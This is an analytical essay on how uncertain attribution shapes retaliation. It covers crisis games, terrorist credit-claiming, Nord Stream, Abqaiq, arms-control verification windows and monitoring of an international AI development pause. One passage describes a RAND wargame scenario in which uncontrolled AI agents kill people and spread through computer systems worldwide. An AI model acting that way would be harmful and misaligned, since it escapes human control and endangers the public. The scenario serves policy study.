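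They checked for this by comparing the answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% expected at random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% at random. The pattern is real, though it mostly reflects a preference for responding in kind. About a third of cadets still wanted to answer a cyberattack with armed force.

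Experiments have produced mixed results on whether an outright denial helps the state that issues it. *Denying the Obvious* finds that some people believe an adversary's denial, which can make it harder for a government to rally support for a response. In a 2023 experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, Americans were about as willing to support an airstrike or war against Russia whether it claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base.

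Governments also hold back when they are privately confident. Saudi Arabia and the United States both blamed Iran for the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities. According to the political scientist Austin Carson, cited by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, a tough military response without conclusive proof or a claim of responsibility would have looked illegitimate and risked losing allies' support. RUSI, a British defense think tank, reports that British officials are often sure who carried out a cyberattack but delay, water down or abandon a public accusation.

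### Three cyberattacks on the United States

Simulated crises are closer to the way governments decide. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri ran a series of games for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and described them in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (2025). Experts played cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack, and at the end of each game the researchers asked them whether the United States was at war.

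| Suspect and target | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, power grid | A few, all indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China, Chicago water plant | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran, Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Players were most aggressive in the Iran game, where many wanted immediate military strikes. In the other two games, they were more restrained because they weren't sure who was responsible. One private security firm blamed the Russian government for the blackout, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency didn't know who had caused it. Some players wanted to accuse Russia anyway, while others wanted to be able to back down if the attackers turned out to be criminals.

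These results can't show how much attribution mattered, because the death toll, confidence in attribution and the enemy's strength all changed together. Iran's guilt was the most certain, but Iran had also killed the most people and was the only one of the three countries without nuclear weapons. The samples were also so small that the Russia game would have matched the Iran game if three players had answered differently. Harding and colleagues recognize these problems and propose 30 to 40 further games that would vary one factor at a time.

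The players' discussions are more informative than their votes. In the Russia scenario, the attack coincided with a new offensive in Ukraine, which made several players more willing to accept weak evidence against Moscow. In the China scenario, a blockade of Taiwan had the same effect. This adjustment is consistent with Bayes' rule if a country is more likely to attack during such a crisis. But a third party could also choose that moment to strike, knowing whom Washington would suspect.

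Waiting also meant giving up less than some players expected. Players with cyber expertise warned that a cyber counterattack on Russia would take weeks to prepare, which would give investigators time to work.

### When each suspect calls for a different response

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organization, ran in 2025 using a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Players acting as the president's senior security advisers must recommend a response without knowing who is responsible. After a week of game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents, not a state, carried out the attacks and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

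In the first round, players favored incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI agents spread.

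The basic model assumes that retaliating against an innocent suspect does the defender the same harm whoever is guilty, but the harm can depend on who that is. Suppose that mobilizing against China is worth 4 to the United States if China did it, −6 if terrorists did, and −20 if an AI did, because the United States would then have alienated the partner it needed most. If there is a 70% chance that China did it and a 30% chance that terrorists did, mobilizing is worth 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If the alternative culprit is an AI instead, it is worth 2.8 − 6 = −3.2. Mobilizing is worthwhile only if the probability that China did it is above 60% in the first case and 83% in the second. A defender therefore needs to know both how likely China is to be guilty and who else might have done it.

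Players said that the possibility of further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, whereas uncertainty about who was responsible had the opposite effect. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

The exercises are good at revealing such conflicts, but they can't show how sure a government would have to be before it retaliated. In the first round, players had no information about who was responsible, and the findings come from notes on their discussions. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. The game was built around an unexplained attack, so it is unsurprising that players demanded faster attribution.

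RAND's ten "Viral Uplift" exercises, which had 119 participants, posed a different problem with blame. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular dangerous actors, and where to set the thresholds for deterrence and escalation. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help against an accident as much as an attack.

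### The Nord Stream explosions

On September 26, 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines from Russia to Germany. Russia had already stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1, and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service.

The suspects in the Nord Stream pipeline bombing kept changing. Ukrainian officials immediately blamed Russia, and many people in the West suspected it too. Russia blamed the British navy in October 2022. In February 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh alleged that US Navy divers had planted the bombs, which the White House denied. A month later, American and German media reported that the evidence pointed to a pro-Ukrainian group that had used a rented yacht. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in early 2024 without naming a culprit.

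NATO said the damage to the Nord Stream pipelines was sabotage and promised a united response to deliberate attacks on its members' infrastructure, but accused nobody. It also sent more ships to patrol the area. Russia asked the UN Security Council for an international investigation, but only China and Brazil voted with it.

German prosecutors eventually issued seven arrest warrants. In October 2026 Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, went on trial in Hamburg. He allegedly led the team that set off at least four bombs at a depth of 70 to 80 meters, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). Prosecutors say in the indictment that Ukrainian state agencies commissioned the attack, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026). Kuznietsov's lawyers say he was in Ukraine at the time, and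 President Zelenskyy denies that his country was involved.

Other countries haven't always helped. Poland detained a second suspect in 2025, but a Warsaw court refused to extradite him, citing a lack of evidence. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had already said that handing him over would not be in Poland's interest. Croatia detained the same man in 2026. The Hamburg hearings will run until June 2027, and the court has set no date for a verdict, according to *Следствие подвели* (Boikov and Kostina, Izvestia, 2026).

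If the indictment is right, retaliating against Russia in 2022 would have punished the wrong party. But doubt about the culprit probably wasn't the main reason for restraint. The explosions killed nobody, the pipelines weren't delivering gas, and an attack on Russia could have led to a much larger war.

The case also shows that a defender may not want to know who was responsible. Germany is Ukraine's biggest supporter against Russia, and Clemens Fischer, an international law expert quoted by Meduza, thinks that a ruling that Ukraine's government took part would make it very hard for Berlin to keep backing Kyiv without conditions. Prosecuting individuals lets Germany respond to the attack without punishing Ukraine, at least until the court rules on who ordered it.

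### How well the threshold model holds up

As in the model, people become more willing to retaliate as they become surer of the culprit, and they demand more certainty for some suspects than for others. The crisis games also support the model's assumption that officials combine the evidence with what they already believe about each suspect.

The model's assumption that a defender always gains by punishing a guilty suspect looks much weaker. Germany has strong reasons not to punish Ukraine, and most of the cadets preferred not to strike Iran even when they thought it was closely tied to the attackers. An attacker that is an ally, or that works through a proxy, may therefore face little risk of punishment even if an investigation identifies it. The version of the model with several weapons partly accounts for this, since it lets the defender choose a milder response. But it doesn't include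 suspects that are only partly responsible for another's attack.

The survey results also suggest that leaders could keep to a fixed retaliation rule more easily against a rival than against an ally. The public is more forgiving of allies, so a promise to retaliate against them would be less credible.

None of these studies tests blame dilution, but a survey could test the defender's side of it by giving all respondents the same evidence against Iran and telling half of them that North Korea had recently stepped up its attacks. If the model is right, that half should be less supportive of punishing Iran.

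## Why some attackers claim credit and others stay silent

Nobody claimed responsibility for the Nord Stream explosions, but other attackers announce what they did within hours, which gives the defender the information it needs to punish them.

### What an attacker gains and loses

Claiming credit for an attack can bring the attacker recruits, money and status. It may also be necessary for winning concessions, because a government can't give in to someone it can't identify, and a threat of more attacks works only if the target knows who is making it. But claiming credit also risks retaliation and public anger.

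Suppose a claim is worth *b* to the attacker, public anger costs it *h* and punishment costs it *F*. Write *q*(claim) and *q*(silent) for its chance of punishment if it claims the attack and if it stays silent. It should claim the attack when

*b* > *F* × [*q*(claim) − *q*(silent)] + *h*.

If *b* is 40, *h* is 10, *F* is 100, and a claim raises the chance of punishment from 20% to 90%, the attacker expects to lose 70 + 10 = 80 by claiming. That is more than *b*, so it stays silent. If the chance of punishment were already 80% without a claim, the attacker would expect to lose only 20 and would claim credit. It would also claim credit if the defender could do it little harm. Claims should therefore be rarest when the defender could do the attacker serious harm but lacks evidence, which is when a claim would help investigators most.

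Some attacks achieve their purpose only if the attacker claims them. Suppose a group would gain 40 by bombing a city to get prisoners released. It has to identify itself to make its demand, so it faces a 90% risk of punishment and is better off not attacking. A spy who would gain 40 from stolen files can stay silent, faces a 20% risk and goes ahead. Poor attribution therefore protects spies and saboteurs much more than it protects attackers who want concessions.

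Silence can also do more than keep attackers safe. Min (2013) argues in *Taking Responsibility* that an anonymous attack can be more frightening, because the public doesn't know who will strike next or why, and the government looks helpless.

### How many attacks do terrorists claim?

Terrorist groups claim only a small share of their attacks. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) puts the share at about one in seven between 1970 and 2011. *Claimed or Unclaimed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which uses a different database, puts it between 8% and 13% a year from 2018 to 2022. The share rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, largely because Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and allied militias claimed many attacks after October 7, 2023.

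The share of attacks that are claimed seems to have been much higher in the past. American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014) gives 61% for the 1970s and 14.5% for the late 1990s to 2004. But Min points out that the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which is the source of most such figures, has recorded claims consistently only since 1998, so some of the fall may come from changes in record-keeping.

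The database's coders work largely from news reports, recording whether a group claimed the attack and, separately, which group was probably responsible. Min's figures for nearly 27,000 successful attacks from 1998 to 2011 show that attribution is harder without a claim.

| | Claimed attacks | Unclaimed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 3,450 | 23,306 |
| Coders could name a responsible group | 97% | 36% |
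| Of those with a recorded level of certainty, share coded as certain | 86% | 31% |

The table probably overstates how much claims help identify attackers, since coders may have named a group and felt certain about it only because it had claimed the attack. *When to take credit for terrorism* (Kearns, 2019) covers 160 countries from 1998 to 2016 and reports attributions for about half of the unclaimed attacks.

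### Rivals, methods and places

Hoffman (2010) argues in *Voice and silence* that groups claim credit for attacks because they compete with one another for support. When several groups are active, their supporters can't tell which group to reward for an attack unless the attacker identifies itself. In international attacks connected with Israel between 1968 and 2004, groups claimed credit more often when there were more rivals.

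Later studies disagree about how far competition between groups increases claims. Kearns found that it did. One of Abrahms and Conrad's four statistical tests linked rivalry to more claims, one linked it to fewer, and two showed no clear effect. Hansen's *Time is of the Essence* (2023) compares Canada and Ireland in the 1960s and 1970s and finds that rivalry made no difference. New groups did claim more of their attacks than established ones, presumably because they were not yet well known.

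One problem is that rivalry is hard to measure. Min counts a country as competitive in any year when the database links attacks to at least two groups. Those years account for 92% of attacks, which leaves few for comparison. Groups claimed 13% of attacks in competitive settings and 12% elsewhere, a difference that grows once Min adjusts for other factors.

The evidence on attack methods is more consistent. Min and Kearns found that groups are more likely to claim suicide attacks, which show that their members are willing to die for the cause. Small Wars Journal reports that groups claimed 23% of coordinated attacks, such as simultaneous strikes on several sites, but only 15% of covert ones, such as ambushes and booby traps.

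Differences between countries are far larger. In Min's data, groups claimed 57% of attacks in Israel, 49% in the United States, 4% in Iraq and less than 1% in Thailand. In *Location, Location, Location*, Hansen and Lemb (2025) used machine learning and found that the country of the attack predicted claims better than the number of casualties or other features of the target. This doesn't explain why countries differ, which could be because of their press, their governments or the groups that operate there. But because they differ so much, Hoffman's findings about Israel may not apply elsewhere.

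A country's type of government may help explain whether groups claim their attacks. Min found that claims were most common in the most democratic and the most autocratic countries, and rarest in between. Democracies face limits on how harshly they can retaliate, so claiming an attack is less dangerous. A very repressive government may punish a group whether or not it claims the attack, so a claim adds little risk. Min suggests that groups in the countries in between may also stay silent because they hope a government that doesn't know whom to punish will lash out at the public and lose its support.

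### Do leaders disown attacks on civilians?

Abrahms and Conrad found that groups claimed 16% of attacks on military and government targets but only 12% of attacks on civilians. After allowing for other factors, they estimate that a group is 29% less likely to claim an attack if the target is civilian. They argue that this is because leaders and fighters want different things. Killing civilians tends to cost a group popular support and harden its enemies' resolve, so experienced leaders often oppose it. Fighters may do it anyway because civilians are easy targets or because it impresses their comrades. The leaders can then choose not to claim the attack.

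The Taliban fit this account. Between 2001 and 2011 they claimed 42% of their attacks on military and government targets and 27% of those on civilians. Their code of conduct told fighters to avoid civilian deaths, and Abrahms and Conrad cite captured internal documents in which senior figures treated such deaths as a political liability. Abrahms and Conrad also mention the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russian-backed insurgents first boasted of shooting down a Ukrainian military plane, then denied involvement when it turned out to be an airliner.

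If leaders stay silent to avoid a backlash, they should be especially unlikely to claim the deadliest attacks on civilians. Three studies that draw on much the same data reached different results. Min found that groups claimed attacks on private citizens less often as the death toll rose, Kearns found that they claimed them more often, and Abrahms and Conrad found that the death toll made no difference.

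Kearns's data run to 2016, five years beyond the other datasets, so they include the height of the Islamic State, whose leaders openly embraced killing civilians. This might explain some of the disagreement. Abrahms and Conrad already treat the Islamic State as an exception, but a few exceptional groups can change the overall pattern if they carry out many attacks.

On average, groups therefore do seem to claim attacks on civilian targets less often than attacks on military ones, but the reason is less certain. Leaders who secretly ordered an unpopular attack would stay just as quiet as leaders whose fighters had disobeyed them, so claim rates alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Abrahms and Conrad also found that larger groups claim fewer attacks. They see this as a sign that leaders of large groups have less control, but acknowledge that small groups may have more need to boast.

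### States that won't confirm or deny

States have more to lose by claiming an attack than most terrorist groups do, because they have territory and can't hide. In *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) argue that hackers almost always have to keep an attack secret beforehand, but that admitting it afterwards is a political choice.

In theory, an attacker should stay silent when it doesn't need the target to do anything, as in espionage. China, for example, denied stealing the personnel records of American federal employees. An attacker that wants to force a concession has more reason to come forward, because claiming a past attack shows it could carry out another. Political hacking groups should also claim attacks more often than states do, since they have a reputation to build and are harder to punish. The Syrian Electronic Army, for example, put its logo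 on websites it had broken into.

A state can also identify itself only to the target. It loses the chance to impress other rivals, but the target can make concessions without the public knowing, and the target's leaders face less pressure to retaliate. In the comparison above, a private message reduces both *h* and the added risk of punishment.

The argument is sensible but very hard to test. Poznansky and Perkoski acknowledge that outsiders can't tell whether a victim doesn't know who attacked it or is only pretending not to. Attackers can also make some threats without revealing who they are. The hackers who stole Sony's files in 2014 could prove they had them by releasing some, so they could blackmail the company under the name of an invented group. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* (2018), Perkoski applied the 2018 version of the argument to Russia's interference in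 the 2016 American election. Russia wanted to influence events rather than publicize a cause, so claiming credit would have brought it little benefit and a greater risk of escalation.

Many accused states neither admit an attack nor deny it. Brown and Fazal argue in *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) that refusing to comment, or issuing a statement that only sounds like a denial, lets a state keep a crisis from escalating while leaving open the possibility that it was responsible. For example, if a rival retaliates only when it is 80% sure who attacked, the attacker might be happy to leave the rival 70% sure, which is enough to make the rival wary of the attacker's abilities. This works only if states sometimes refuse to comment on attacks they didn't carry out, because if innocent states always denied involvement, refusing to comment would reveal guilt.

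States sometimes stay silent even about open military force. In April 2026 an airstrike crippled an oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the United Arab Emirates was responsible, but the UAE has not publicly acknowledged carrying out the strike.

### False claims and the attack on Abqaiq

*Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) describes four ways a group can lie about responsibility. It can claim somebody else's attack, carry out a false flag, accuse a rival of an attack the group itself had no part in, or stay silent about its own attack. A false claim can make a weak group look strong or deny a rival the credit.

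Attacks on soldiers and officials seem to draw competing claims of responsibility more often than attacks on civilians do. In Abrahms and Conrad's data, more than one group claimed the attack in 15% of cases with military or official targets and 9% of those with civilian targets, although only 665 cases had the necessary information. In 2018, after gunmen killed 25 people at a military parade in the Iranian city of Ahvaz, both an Arab separatist group and the Islamic State claimed the attack. The separatists later withdrew their claim.

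On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, quickly claimed responsibility. The United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia dismissed the claim and blamed Iran, which denied involvement, according to RNZ (2020).

UN experts also rejected the Houthi claim, because they doubted that the weapons could have reached the plants from Houthi territory. In their confidential report, they wrote that the Houthis "did not launch the attacks". In the published version, they more cautiously called the Houthis "unlikely to be responsible", and The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* notes that they did not blame Iran. The US government nevertheless said the report supported its conclusion that Iran was responsible, according to the research organization Crisis Group. The weapons' range is good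 evidence that the attackers were not in Houthi territory, but it doesn't by itself identify them.

Claiming the attack added little to the Houthis' risk, because a Saudi-led coalition had been bombing them since 2015. The claim also made them look able to cripple the Saudi oil industry. If Iran was responsible, the claim gave it some cover, even if Washington wasn't convinced.

Bayes' rule shows why such a claim deserves little weight. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 30% chance that the Houthis carried out an attack and a 70% chance that Iran did, and that the Houthis would claim 95% of their own attacks. If they would also claim 80% of Iran's attacks, their claim raises the probability that they are responsible to only 34%, compared with 80% if they would claim just 10% of Iran's attacks. A claim is also more convincing if it includes details only the attacker could know or exposes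 the group to punishment it would otherwise have escaped.

### When silence becomes evidence

Credible claims can undo blame dilution. In the earlier example where A attacked at 60% of its opportunities and B at 20%, evidence that was right 70% of the time put suspicion of B at only 44%, too low for retaliation. Now suppose A credibly claims 90% of its attacks and B never claims any. If nobody claims an attack and the evidence points to B, the suspicion of B is

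(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.158 = 89%.

Attacker A strikes as often as before, but attacker B can no longer hide its attacks among A's, because A has claimed most of its own.

A can exploit its reputation for taking credit. If A attacks and stays silent, and the evidence correctly points to A, the defender sees only a 41% chance that A is guilty, compared with 88% if neither suspect ever made claims. Such a group therefore has a good chance of escaping blame for the few attacks it wants to hide. It can't do this often, because the defender would learn to treat its silence as weaker evidence of innocence.

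A defender can protect itself by checking how often a group claims each kind of attack. The Taliban did not claim 73% of the attacks they carried out on civilians, so their silence after such an attack was weak evidence of innocence. If the defender initially puts the probability that the Taliban were responsible at 50%, and the Taliban never claim other groups' attacks, their silence lowers that probability only to 42%.

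A group's reported claim rate is probably too high, because researchers calculate it from the attacks they can trace to the group, and they are more likely to miss the ones it didn't claim. Small Wars Journal reports that the Baloch Liberation Front, a separatist group in Pakistan, claimed 95% of its attacks. If it also carried out attacks that nobody linked to it, its true claim rate is lower, and its silence after an attack is weaker evidence of innocence.

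## When the culprit is identified too late

An attacker that stays silent may also gain time. In most cases so far, the delay didn't protect the attacker completely, because a late punishment would still have hurt. Germany put a suspect in the Nord Stream bombing on trial four years after the explosions. But if a violation gives the violator a decisive advantage, such as a new weapon, the defender may become unable to punish it at all. The response window is the time between the start of such a violation and the point when a response can no longer undo its advantage.

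### After detection, what?

In the late 1950s, most of the debate about arms control concerned how to detect cheating. The strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection won't deter violators unless they also expect the consequences to outweigh their gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which warned that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

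Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance that existed before the agreement and going further to punish the violator. Restoring the balance is a weak threat. Suppose a violation would gain the violator 50 if it went undetected, and the defender would cancel the whole gain if it detected the violation. Even with a 90% chance of detection, the violator would gain 5 on average, compared with nothing for complying. To be deterred, it must expect to end up worse off than if it had complied, which here requires an additional loss of at least 5.6 whenever it is caught.

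To make that threat, the defender must be willing to spend more on defence and risk an arms race. Iklé doubted that world opinion or economic sanctions could replace this, partly because the injured country might not want to endanger other policies it cared about more.

Germany's rearmament shows what can happen when nobody responds in time. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. In 1935 the German government announced an air force and conscription. Britain and France knew who had broken the treaty, but they didn't use force, and Germany became harder to stop every year. By contrast, when American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, the United States had time for years of diplomatic pressure, because one unfinished radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. NIPP's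 *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study from an American think tank, uses both cases to answer Iklé's question.

The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within about three months, because spent fuel takes longer to turn into a bomb. A 1978 American law calls the same idea "timely warning". But the agency estimates that plutonium already in metal form could become bomb components in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still detect a diversion too late.

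Responding also takes time, and every month a government spends persuading its partners uses up part of the response window. Roberts points out that many American allies had come to distrust US evidence of treaty violations, partly because the Reagan administration failed to prove its claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. States that a violation doesn't threaten may also see little reason to help. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance.

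### The chance of catching a violator in time

Suppose evidence that would expose a violator turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that nothing turns up during the window is e^(−*mw*), so the defender catches the violator in time with probability

1 − e^(−*mw*).

With one finding every ten months on average, *m* is 0.1. The defender then has a 70% chance of catching the violator in time if the window is 12 months, but only 45% if it is six months. To get back to 70% with the six-month window, the defender would need findings twice as often. If the window is 12 months but the defender needs three months to organize a response, only findings in the first nine months are useful, and the chance is 59%.

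Inspections can also lengthen the window by forcing a violator to work slowly or on a small scale. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) therefore considers both how much inspections reduce the value of cheating and how much they raise the risk of detection.

### A pause in AI development

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the formula to an agreement between two countries to pause development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Either could secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and they race.

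Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. The threat to resume development is therefore credible, because a country whose rival is advancing gets 1.0 by resuming and only 0.6 by continuing to pause.

The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader. At the start this is 12 months, twice its original lag, because 81% of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and those run out as the follower gets closer.

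Secretly advancing is worth 1.0 if the follower is caught in time and 3.2 otherwise, so the pause deters it when

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5.

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, the leader needs about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A secret advance would then still succeed 68% of the time, but it isn't worth trying because success would raise the follower's payoff by only 0.7, while being caught would lower it by 1.5.

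A government might not accept a 68% chance that cheating would succeed, even if its rival had no reason to cheat. Cutting that chance to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month, six times as many. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Before that loss, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a secret advance at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time.

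### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but a secret program that starts later has more computing power, so it closes the gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
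| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race. They start to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months.

Gan also calculates how this date moves when one part of the example changes.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
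|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries have less reason to cheat and are willing to pay more for monitoring. The 31.8-month limit comes from the 36-month length of the proposed pause. After 31.8 months, the pause would end before a secret program could catch up.

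In this model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop it from shrinking. Both countries would have to verify the freeze, and a hidden stock of chips would make the window shrink again.

### How far to trust the date

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost behind the 18.9-month date for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, so the date isn't a forecast. The finding that a fixed lead gives less and less time is more reliable, because it depends only on the follower's growing ability to catch up.

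The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, if the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being overtaken is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's program.

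The threat to resume development is also less credible if a race would be very dangerous. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation puts it at 80% if the race begins at the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than race it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The pause can then hold only until month 10.4. Two governments that took the danger seriously enough to want a pause might therefore have trouble enforcing it in the first six months.

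Gan also leaves out false findings. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one ends the pause, whether or not anybody has cheated. Cheating doesn't become more attractive, because a false finding would also interrupt a secret advance. But the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35, so the countries will fund less monitoring, and the limit moves to about month 16. Other omissions may understate the incentive to comply. For example, the game has only one round of decisions, but the prospect of renewing the agreement could give both countries another reason to comply.

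### When the finding names the wrong suspect

With only two countries, each knows whom to blame for a secret advance. The following extension to many suspects is not in Gan's paper.

Suppose a finding identifies the right suspect with probability *a*, and the defender can stop a violation only by responding to the right suspect. Useful findings then arrive at a rate of *am* instead of *m*, and the chance of catching the violator in time is 1 − e^(−*amw*). If only half the findings identify the right suspect, the defender needs twice as many for the same chance. In Gan's example, the required rate at the start of the pause rises from 0.032 to 0.064 a month. That is more than the 0.056 either country will pay for, so the pause can't hold even on the first day.

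The accuracy needed also rises as the window shrinks. At the maximum tolerable rate, findings must be right about the suspect 57% of the time at the start, 80% after a year and 97% after 18 months. An agreement could therefore fail simply because attribution didn't become more accurate.

This calculation is optimistic in assuming that wrong findings do no harm. If the defender punished innocent suspects because of such findings, complying would be worth less. But the calculation is pessimistic in another respect, because several weak findings against the same suspect could together be convincing.

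Identifying the culprit late is a problem only for responses that need a target, such as sanctions and military strikes. A leader can resume its own development knowing only that somebody cheated, because doing so protects its position whoever it was. But ending the pause also punishes every country that kept to it, much as a cartel's price war punishes firms that didn't cheat.

### Attacking before there is proof

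A defender that expects proof to come too late may attack without it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in new weapons and a rival that can start a preventive war before the weapons are ready. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If the investment may stay hidden, the state is tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack even if it has found nothing.

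The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix show how much the outcome depends on detection. Suppose a secret program costs the state 20 and would shift 100 from its rival to itself, and a preventive war costs the rival 40. The rival always attacks if it detects the program. If it detects nothing, each side has to be unpredictable. The state could safely arm undetected if the rival never attacked without evidence, but if the rival always attacked, the state would never arm and the attacks would be pointless.

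| Chance of detecting a real program | Chance of preventive war | Share of wars against a state that was not arming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 53% |
| 50% | 71% | 36% |
| 70% | 66% | 16% |
| More than 80% | 0% | – |

As detection improves, the share of wars that are mistaken falls much faster than the chance of war. War stops once the chance of detection exceeds 80%, because a secret program would then escape detection less than a fifth of the time, and its expected gain would be below its cost of 20. The state then doesn't arm, and its rival has no reason to attack. The high rates of war in the other rows come from the numbers chosen here, but Debs and Monteiro prove that both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken fall as detection improves.

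The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the obvious example of a mistaken preventive war. The US government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. Less than two weeks before the invasion, Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. Nothing suggests that Iraq was within months of a nuclear weapon, so the response window was probably long enough to let the inspectors continue. Governments that want to act may also benefit from understating the window's length.

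In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), the rival chooses when to attack. Unless the two sides make a deal, it watches the nuclear program and waits to attack until success seems imminent. Waiting gives it time to learn more and perhaps avoid a war. But the rival may be surprised by the weapon if it underestimates the program's progress, or fight an unnecessary war if it overestimates it. Proposals to sabotage an opponent's AI projects before they succeed face the same two risks.

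The last safe moment to attack may also come well before the weapon is ready. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating, and said that a later attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

Waiting affects negotiations too. Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear program are most likely when the program is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to offer the state more, though a rival can enforce it with the threat of immediate war. A state that expects a generous late deal will therefore refuse an early one and continue its program. If the rival misjudges how close the program is to success, it may make its offer too late.

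### When slower information helps

When evidence about one another's actions is unreliable, patient partners can cooperate better if they receive it late and in batches. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) show this in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, which separates the effect of caring more about the future from the effect of learning sooner what has happened. Both help cooperation in the same way if partners can observe one another perfectly.

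The cartel from the section on collective punishment shows why. Its prices collapse in 10% of months when nobody cheats and in 40% of months when one firm does. With monthly reports, it needed three-month price wars, which cut average profits from 10 to 8.6.

Suppose the firms instead learn the prices for two months at once and start a price war only if both months were bad. If everyone is honest, this happens after 1% of reports. Cheating in one of the two months raises the chance to 4%. Because the increase is small, the price war has to last 25 months to deter cheating, but it happens so rarely that average profits rise to 9.3. The scheme depends on the delay, because a firm that learned after the first month that prices had held up could cheat in the second without risking a price war.

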